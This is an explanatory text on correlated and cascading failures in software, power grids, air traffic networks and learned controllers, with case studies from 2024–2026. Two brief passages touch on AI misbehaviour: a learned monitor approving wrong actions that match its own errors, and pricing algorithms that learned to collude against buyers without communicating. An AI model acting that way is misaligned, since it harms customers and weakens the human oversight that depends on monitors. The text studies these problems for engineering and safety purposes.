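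The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about once in 1,400 tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, since the specification was clear on both points.

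Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students objected that the study's programming process was casual, its programmers were students, its testing was inadequate and its versions had little potential for diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also say they could find no evidence that the critics' own later experiment had tested for independence. Their best answer is a NASA study of 20 programs. Those programs were written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and their failures were also not independent. The complaint about scale is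 stronger, because the longest of the 27 programs had only 1,004 lines.

Knight and Leveson never claimed that their experiment proved multi-version programming useless, though it is sometimes taken that way. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed about once in 25,000 tests, some 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed only about once in 900,000 tests. A β of roughly 6% would produce the observed result.

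Coding agents have now made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in a million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

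Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the paper presents as strong evidence for the method. The improvement is real, but more than half of the original failures came from a single bad version, which any two better ones can outvote. Voting did not correct the mistakes that versions shared. The trios that failed at all did so on an average of 416 inputs, nearly all of the 429 on which more than one version failed.

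Mixing models from different companies helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

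### Hard demands

Programs written independently to solve the same problem can still fail together. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) attribute this to some demands being harder to handle correctly than others.

Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on one hard demand in ten and never on an easy one. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Both fail on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. Neither program affects the other, but if the first fails, the demand must be a hard one, so the second has a one in ten chance of failing too.

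In general, the chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the programs' chances of failing on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far they find the same demands hard. It would be negative if each program were strong where the other was weak, and the pair would then do better than independence. The trouble is that engineers seldom know its value. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very low failure rates. An engineer who had enough failure-free demands to show the pair's rate directly would no longer need the multiplication.

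### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. Their work came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of code. The other is hard-wired and does much less, so it might plausibly contain no design faults.

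Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby ask whether B is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its safety function however long it runs. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The pair then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design that stays the same from one demand to the next, so a hard demand for A reveals nothing about it. That makes the multiplication legitimate:

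P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The figure for B means that if a hundred teams built such a channel and checked it equally well, one would contain a fault that matters. Testing alone could hardly show that a program will never fail, but a short design and a formal proof can make it reasonable to be 99% confident that it won't.

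In the water tank, A could be a learned pump controller and B could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 4.5 metres. The formula covers only design faults, so the utility would have to account separately for the chance that the float rusts in place.

The bound assumes that either channel can reach the safe state alone, with almost no machinery between them. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 depended on such machinery. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system was supposed to let the healthier one send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one it rated healthier could not transmit. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

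Perfection must also mean meeting the real safety requirement, not just the specification. A float switch that cuts the power at exactly the specified height would still let the street flood if someone had specified a height above the rim.

Finally, the bound treats both probabilities as known, but assessors have to estimate them. An assessor who suspected that the designers misunderstood the plant would have more doubt about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both, which gives approximately C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They suggest one in 100,000 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommended for common-cause faults. The total in the example becomes one in 50,000. If engineers reduced both probabilities to one in 10,000, the product would shrink to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because,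 as with β, the common causes would set the limit.

A backup that can stop the pump can also stop it for no reason, and the formula leaves out such false alarms.

### When both channels are learned

A learned component suits the role of A much better than that of B. An operator can estimate how often it fails, within the limits of testing, but claiming that it is perfect would require a clear safety property and a design simple enough to check against it. The arrangement is most valuable outside the training conditions. If the learned controller always fails in a freak storm, P(A fails) rises to 1, but a flood still requires a fault in B or a cause common to both.

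A second learned model used as the backup could do everything the first one does, but if both were trained on the same ten mild winters, both will be extrapolating in the first severe one. In Littlewood and Rushby's model, the severe winter is a hard demand for both.

The best measurements of shared errors come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a set of 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks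 the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than one who picks two mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A learned monitor could fail in the same way, by approving wrong actions that it would have chosen itself.

Voting among several models can also do worse than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models probably explain part of the gap, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

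Forecasting models can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If n forecasts are equally good and the errors of each pair have correlation r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √(r + (1 − r)/n). Averaging seven forecasts therefore reduces the typical error by 62% if their errors are independent, but by only 10% if the correlation is 0.77. ERCOT's battery forecast averages seven models, so its accuracy in unusual weather depends heavily on how correlated their errors are.

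Power-grid models may share fewer mistakes than language models, which learn from much the same text. But in de Jong and colleagues' simulated grid experiment, the plain network and the graph network both matched the expert less often on unfamiliar outages, despite their different structures. An operator pairing them would need to know whether they went wrong at the same moments, and the published averages do not show this.

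### Shared vendors and cloud providers

Two products with different names can contain much the same model. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models, but a buyer who installed one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

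Channels that run different models can still depend on the same computers. Suppose a utility buys demand forecasts from two vendors, and each service is unavailable for one hour in 1,000, or nearly nine hours a year. If the outages are independent, the utility has no forecast for about 32 seconds a year. If instead both vendors rent computing from the same cloud provider, and its outages cause half of each vendor's downtime, the utility has no forecast for more than four hours a year. The utility could not detect this difference from either vendor's availability figures, and the vendors may not know that they share a provider.

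Sites with no other connection can also fail together if they share a vendor. If 1,000 pump controllers in different towns each fail once in 10,000 hours, local crews can cope as long as the failures come one at a time. But if 5% of those failures come from a vendor service that all the controllers need, all 1,000 will stop in the same hour about once every 23 years, and there will not be enough crews. The cause could be a faulty update, an expired security certificate, or a retrained model that the vendor sends to every customer on the same night.

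Running the backup on site, with its own sensor and no network connection, removes many of these shared causes. To find the rest, an operator can list everything each channel needs, including sensors, power, network links, login services, training data, the suppliers' own suppliers and people, and look for items on both lists. At NATS, for example, the engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home that morning and took an hour and a half to reach the site.

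## How a local fault spreads through connected systems

Components can fail together because they share a program, a sensor or a cloud provider, but even those that share nothing can do so if a problem in one causes a problem in the next. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. It can start with a fault that would hardly matter by itself, such as a tripped power line or a badly configured router, and it often spreads through equipment that is working as designed.

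### Load that moves to the neighbours

When a power line goes out of service, the electricity it carried immediately flows through the remaining lines without anyone directing it. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, bring 210 megawatts into a city, so each normally carries 70. If a tree knocks out one line, the other two have to carry 105 each. Unless operators quickly reduce demand, those lines overheat or protective equipment disconnects them, and the city loses its supply. If the city were drawing 180 megawatts, losing one line would not overload the other two, because each would carry only 90.

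A group of n equal lines can lose one without overload only if each carries no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity. The limit is 67% for three lines and 90% for ten. Real grids are more complicated because power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, not their capacities, so one line can be overloaded while the line beside it has spare capacity.

Load also moves between airports, but more slowly. If one airport closes, aircraft divert to others nearby, which then run short of gates. Air traffic managers can respond by holding later flights on the ground. A grid operator can't delay the flow of electricity in this way and may have to disconnect customers instead.

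### Shared resources that run out

Unrelated programs often share a network link, a processor or a disk. Suppose a water utility's pump controller and security cameras use the same link. If a faulty camera floods it with data, the controller's messages have to wait.

Message delays grow much faster than the load on a link. In the simplest queueing model, messages arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time. The average time to get a message through is s/(1 − u), where s is the average handling time and u is the share of time the server is busy. If handling takes 10 milliseconds on average, a message takes an average of 20 milliseconds when the server is busy half the time, 100 at 90% and a full second at 99%. A link at 90% still has a tenth of its capacity left, but using most of that tenth makes it ten times slower. At 99%, a breaker that needs its command within 200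 milliseconds would usually get it too late.

### Wrong data that looks right

Faults can also spread through data. If the link between the water tank and the control room breaks, the operator's screen may keep showing the last reading, and a frozen reading of 3.5 metres looks the same as a steady water level. Engineers can timestamp each reading and reject old ones, but they must then decide what the pump should do when there is no recent reading.

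Processing sensor data can hide an error. Suppose the tank has five level sensors and the controller uses their average. The water is at 3.5 metres when one sensor fails and reads 0. Anyone looking at the five readings would spot the problem, but their average is 2.8 metres, which is plausible. It is also below the 3-metre mark, so the pump starts. The controller will stop the pump when the average reaches 4 metres, but by then the water will be at 5 metres, the rim of the tank. The median, or middle reading, would have been right throughout. If the utility later trains a demand model on the stored averages, the model's developers will have no sign that a sensor was broken.

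A component can also fail partially, so that it appears healthy from some parts of the system and failed from others. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes this as gray failure. For example, a monitor might get a reply from the pump controller every ten seconds and leave the backup switched off, even though the controller's commands never reach the pump. The paper argues that a better detector can't fully solve this, because no mechanism can guarantee that all parts of the system will have consistent information within a fixed time when network delays are unpredictable.

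### Retries and metastable failure

A program that gets no answer to a request usually sends it again. This helps if the network lost the first request. If the server is overloaded, though, every retry gives it more work.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives the example of a service that nominally handles 300 requests a second and receives 280. Suppose it freezes for ten seconds, and clients retry once after waiting five seconds. When the service recovers, at least 2,800 requests are waiting, which is more than nine seconds of work. New requests join the back of the queue, wait more than five seconds and are sent again, so 560 now arrive every second. The server can handle only 300 of them, so the queue grows and the overload continues long after the freeze has ended. The server runs at full capacity, but nearly all its answers arrive after the clients have stopped waiting for them.

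Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a trigger pushes a system into a degraded state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. This can happen without any broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs. The root cause is often a feature added to make the system faster or more reliable, such as retries.

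Recovering from this state takes more than repairing the original fault. In the example, operators could turn retries off, which would reduce arrivals to 280 a second and let the queue shrink by 20 a second. A backlog of 12,000 requests would then take ten minutes to clear, unless they discarded it. With retries still on, they would have to cut new requests to below 150 a second, because retries double the load and capacity is 300 a second. That could mean turning away almost half the users, even though the service handled 280 requests a second without trouble in the morning.

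By the same arithmetic, the service recovers from any brief freeze by itself if it receives fewer than 150 requests a second. Between 150 and 300, it works normally but is vulnerable. Staying below 150 would leave half of the capacity idle. Charapko, who helped write the 2021 paper, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that large systems can reasonably operate in the vulnerable range because so much spare capacity is expensive. Charapko recommends protecting the vulnerable components and making triggers less likely to cause a failure.

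Metastable failures are fairly common in cloud computing. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, searched public incident reports for examples. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they studied 22 cases from 11 organisations, and retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable. The sample covers only organisations that publish such reports, so it can't show how often these failures occur in control rooms.

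Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended their paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. If he is right, methods from those fields should help with prediction. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine queueing theory with simulation to find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. In the example, finding the limit of 150 took one division, but this is harder in practice because an engineer needs to know the retry rules of every program that calls the service. If some of them retry three times, the limit could be as low as 75.

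### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio traffic between remote sites and air traffic controllers. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, has been replacing the copper lines with optical fibre and the 20-year-old routers with newer equipment. By December 2026 the FAA had converted 3,700 lines and had 1,500 left.

A radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, was among those due for new equipment. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that technicians first tried and failed to install the router there on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). They returned on Friday 13 November, but the router "couldn't configure itself properly" because of a flaw in the fibre line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide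 ground stop* (2026) quotes Bedford's description. A technician eventually forced the installation through. Bedford said this flooded the backup copper line with messages, and the flood then spread across the network.

The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). This small load was enough to destabilise old equipment that uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each connection its own time slot on a line. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers and at several facilities that handle traffic near airports. The faults were intermittent and sometimes affected both the primary and backup lines.

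At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which kept departing aircraft at their airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could talk to and track the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, all of which landed safely. Investigators found excess network traffic coming from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Once L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilised. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

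AI played no part in this. The flood came from conventional network equipment, and both the government and SMART's developer denied that the tool was involved, as Ortutay and Funk reported.

L3Harris (2026) explains the failure differently from Bedford. It blames an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by a recent copper-to-fibre upgrade, and says years of testing did not reveal the incompatibility. Its statement does not mention the failed first attempt or a forced installation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that the device had performed exactly as configured. HPE's chief executive had earlier said the device was not a router but a bridge between old and new kinds of circuit.

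Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy largely sided with Bedford. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy blamed L3Harris for a wrong configuration and inadequate monitoring, but admitted that the government should have supervised the company better. Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation work and response to the incident. The company said it would cooperate fully.

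The accounts of Bedford and L3Harris could both be true. Two types of router can be incompatible for years without causing trouble until somebody forces a half-configured device onto the network. Bedford told Congress much the same, describing a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements coincided. The dispute is mostly about who should have prevented the failure. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, since L3Harris has a contract worth up to $3.5 billion and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. The FAA's first statement blamed the instability on its old network rather than its modernisation work. That is only partly convincing, because the flood began with a new device and a fibre upgrade. The cause Bedford gave is still preliminary.

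The government says that 68 similar devices had gone into service without trouble. By the zero-failure bound, that record supports a claim that at most about one installation in 23 goes wrong. The true rate may be higher, since a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, according to MPR News.

To prevent a repeat, the FAA turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. Installation of the new devices stopped on 17 November. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for a software change as a more permanent fix. HPE says it is not that manufacturer, and Cisco, which made the old routers, has not commented.

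On the public evidence, this was probably not a metastable failure. The network recovered once L3Harris cut off the two sources, whereas a metastable overload would have continued without them. Duffy did describe "a loop of data", so part of the flood may have sustained itself, but nobody has published enough detail to tell.

### How large a cascade becomes

The branching-process model gives a rough estimate of a cascade's size. Suppose t components fail at the start and each failure causes r more on average. The t initial failures cause tr others, those cause tr², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

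t + tr + tr² + tr³ + … = t/(1 − r)

With one initial failure, an r of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 failures, an r of 0.9 gives 10, and an r of 0.99 gives 100. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 failures, and the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. (The queueing formula has the same shape, which is why the busy link slowed down so abruptly.)

These are averages, and most cascades are much smaller. The table assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many neighbours each have a small chance of failing.

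| r | Expected total | Median total | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 37% | 7% |

In daily operation, a system with an r of 0.99 looks much like one with an r of 0.9. In both, about four in ten faults go no further, and half of all cascades involve at most two failures. The tenfold difference in average cascade size comes from rare, very large cascades. If a system with an r of 0.99 has ten initial faults a year, it has roughly an even chance of avoiding a cascade of more than 100 failures that year. After such a year of small, contained faults, its engineers might conclude that their protections work well.

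Operators could try to estimate r, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, from their records. Since each initial failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, r is the share of all failures that other failures caused. But this estimate is too low if the records don't yet include a large cascade. When r is 0.99, cascades of up to 100 failures average about 8 failures each, so records containing only those cascades would give an estimate of about 0.87.

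The value of r also changes with the load. In the city with three power lines, losing one line causes no further failures at 180 megawatts and two at 210, so r jumps from 0 to 2. Once r reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until no components are left to fail or someone splits the system into separate parts. The model also assumes that every failure has the same average effect, but losing a main line does more damage than losing a side street's supply. The model explains why risk rises so steeply near the limit, but operators can't use it to identify which lines are most critical.

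### Sectors that depend on each other

Cascades can also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. On 19 September 2025, data services from Frontier, a local telecommunications company, failed in several places and caused an outage at the FAA facility that handles arrivals and departures around Dallas (FOX 4, *DFW Airport, Love Field disruption caused by 'multiple failures' of telecommunications equipment*). All flights at the two main airports stopped for more than an hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Hundreds of Flights Snarled at Dallas Airports Over Equipment Issues, FAA Says* (2025).

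In Dallas the failure spread in one direction, from telecommunications to aviation. Power grids and communication networks depend on each other, because grid operators need data links and data links need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) studied this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, motivated by a 2003 blackout in Italy.

One model of cascading failure has two networks, and every node in each needs a particular partner in the other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest surviving part of its own network. If some power stations fail, their partners in the communication network fail too, which cuts off other communication nodes. Those nodes also fail, along with their partners in the power network, and so on until the failures stop or no nodes are left.

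The coupled networks are much more fragile than a single one. If nodes have four links on average, placed at random, a single network keeps a large connected part, which shrinks gradually, until about 75% of its nodes have failed. In the coupled pair, losing only 39% of the nodes in one network destroys both, and the collapse is abrupt. If the initial loss is just below that threshold, about 31% of the nodes in each network still work after the cascade, but almost none do if it is just above.

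The main objection to models based only on connections is that they ignore how electricity flows. A power station can be connected to a city and still be unable to supply it because the lines between them are full, and losing one line can overload another far away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared connection-based measures with simulated blackouts in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. The two approaches showed some similar trends, but their results were only mildly correlated for individual simulations, and they identified different attacks as the most damaging.

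*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) models the flow of power and, unlike the 2010 model, lets a control system use communication to respond to overloads during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of the 2017 model, more coupling between the grid and the communication network made the grid less vulnerable.

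The two results depend on different assumptions about what happens to a component when its partner fails. In Buldyrev and colleagues' 2010 model, a substation that loses its data link stops working. A real substation would usually keep carrying power, and staff could operate it by hand, so the later model seems closer to most grids today. But if a utility moved a substation's control software to a distant data centre and left nothing on site to take over, the substation would behave more like one in the 2010 model.

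### Controllers that adapt to one another

Controllers can affect each other without exchanging data, by acting on the same process. Suppose three pumping stations feed one water main. Once a minute, each station measures the pressure and makes a change that would correct 80% of the error if it acted alone.

One station that corrects 80% of a pressure error every minute reduces an error of 10 units to 2 and then to 0.4, so any of the stations would pass a test by itself. Two stations responding to the same error correct 160% of it, so a pressure that is 10 units too low becomes 6 too high, then 3.6 too low, and the swings die out. Three stations correct 240%, so the pressure goes from 10 too low to 14 too high, then to almost 20 too low, and the swings keep growing until a pump reaches its limit or a pipe bursts. In general, n stations that each correct a fraction g of the error multiply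 it by 1 − ng every minute, and the swings grow if ng is more than 2.

Hand-written controllers can do this too. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces metastable failures to a similar source, combining systems that would each settle into a good state alone. But an engineer can find the 80% in a hand-written controller's code and do the multiplication. A learned controller's response may be 50% at one pressure and 90% at another, and retraining may change both figures.

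Retraining can also create an unplanned coupling between stations. A station that retrains on last month's data adapts to how its neighbours behaved that month. If all three retrain on the same night, each starts the next day adapted to controllers that have since been replaced. This is distribution shift caused by the controllers themselves, so it could occur even if the utility sees no change in its pipes or customers.

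There is little evidence on how often any of this would happen. The traffic-signal experiment by Kwesiga and colleagues covered a single intersection, so it could not show what happens when neighbouring signals learn at the same time. Some of the clearest evidence comes from an economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with cuts of their own and then gradually returned to high prices. Learned programs can therefore become closely coupled just by sharing an environment. The outcome was bad for buyers but stable, so it does not show that learned controllers would make a grid or a water main unstable.

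There seems to be no documented case of learned controllers destabilising each other in working infrastructure, but very few operate there, let alone side by side. Tools that only advise could interact in a similar way. Suppose a line of storms has one gap that can take 20 flights an hour, and the planning tools of four airlines each suggest it for 10 flights an hour. If the dispatchers all agree, 40 flights an hour head for the gap, and FAA managers have to turn half of them away. Testing the tools one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each suggests a good route for its own airline.

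## How many separate protective shutdowns can add up to a system failure

Most equipment on a power grid protects itself by disconnecting. If the voltage leaves the range a machine can tolerate, a relay (a switch triggered by a measurement) disconnects the machine before it burns out. This is good fail-safe design for a single machine. But each disconnection also changes the voltage for the machines still connected, and when many disconnect together, that change can do more harm than the original disturbance.

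Suppose a region has twenty solar plants. The first disconnects when the voltage reaches 430 kilovolts (kV), the second at 431, the third at 432 and so on, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 430 kV, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 431.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, raising it to 433 kV, which disconnects the third and fourth, and soon all twenty are offline. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, the voltage would stop at 430.5 kV with nineteen plants still running.

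The outcome depends on how many plants disconnect for each kilovolt of voltage rise, multiplied by how many kilovolts each disconnection adds. That product is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. It corresponds to the cascade model's r, the number of further failures each failure causes.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

Northern Virginia has a dense cluster of data centres with their own backup power. When the grid voltage dips, batteries or flywheels take over immediately, and diesel generators start if the problem lasts.

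At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line there and left a permanent short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) reconstructs what followed. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid.)

Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, for example when a branch brushes a wire and falls away. Utilities therefore program breakers to reconnect a line automatically and test whether the fault has gone. This line's breakers made three attempts, staggered between its two ends. The fault was still there each time, so the area's voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, even though the line's protection cleared the fault correctly every time.

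| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Many of the data centres had control logic that counts dips. With typical settings, three dips within one minute switch the building to backup power, where it stays until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. The designers presumably reasoned that a grid with three dips in a minute is in trouble, and that batteries meant for short gaps should not have to keep supplying the building.

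When the count reached three at the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours, although the voltage had been low for a total of only 0.17 seconds. The whole event removed about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

The counters would have stayed below three if their window had been ten seconds instead of a minute, or if the utility had delayed every reconnection attempt after the second dip by 45 seconds. But people at different companies programmed the breakers and the counters, and each setting was reasonable by itself.

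When that much demand disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using. The surplus speeds up their rotors, which raises the grid's frequency. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to 60. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which push voltage up. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous, but noted that planners had prepared the grid for sudden losses of generation and not for losses of demand on this scale.

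The type of backup affects how fast demand returns. A building with ordinary batteries reconnects to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers, unless a counter has locked it out. Some buildings use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these buildings back by hand.

### A larger loss two years later

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another 230-kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power as the line's protection cleared the fault. This protective switch reduced demand on the grid and raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect.

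PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. The two drops add up to slightly more, perhaps because some buildings returned to the grid between them. Operators cut generation, adjusted equipment to lower the voltage, and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 the standard allows. The event did no serious damage to reliability, but it was two and a half times the size of either the 2024 event or another in February 2025.

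"This was a normally cleared fault," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. He thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early.

Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs such buildings, largely agrees in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), an opinion piece in POWER Magazine. Savalia works for Amazon Web Services but writes in a personal capacity. From inside a data centre, Savalia writes, the day was a success because the batteries took over and the computers kept running. Designers choose cautious thresholds because switching to battery costs the owner almost nothing, while a dropped rack of servers is very expensive. Companies then copied the same reference designs from one campus to the next. The result resembles a common-cause failure with a high β, although no equipment failed.

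### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The sequence in Virginia ended after a second wave that was smaller than the first, but in Spain it continued until the whole peninsula had lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe driven by rising voltage.

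Some equipment on an alternating-current grid raises the voltage by producing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Other equipment lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a plant pulled the voltage down less when its output fell.

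The trouble began with two periods of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

| Time | Event |
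|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two oscillations, which operators damp |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
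| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

The three big losses came within about 20 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025) report in *The Iberian Blackout* that the generation near Granada was absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power just before it disconnected. They estimate that the 500 MW reduction in the previous minute had already removed about 100 megavars of absorption. Each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants, some of which then reached their own limits. This is the same feedback as in the invented region of twenty plants, except that the steps were unequal and nobody had a full list of the plants' settings.

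Spain allowed its 400-kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while the usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some plants had relays set below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

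Operators could not have seen the danger by watching the transmission voltage alone. Just before the first big loss, it was 417.9 kV near Granada, within even the stricter European limit. Albustami and Taha point out that the relay that triggers a shutdown often measures the voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, where it can be too high while the voltage on the main grid looks normal.

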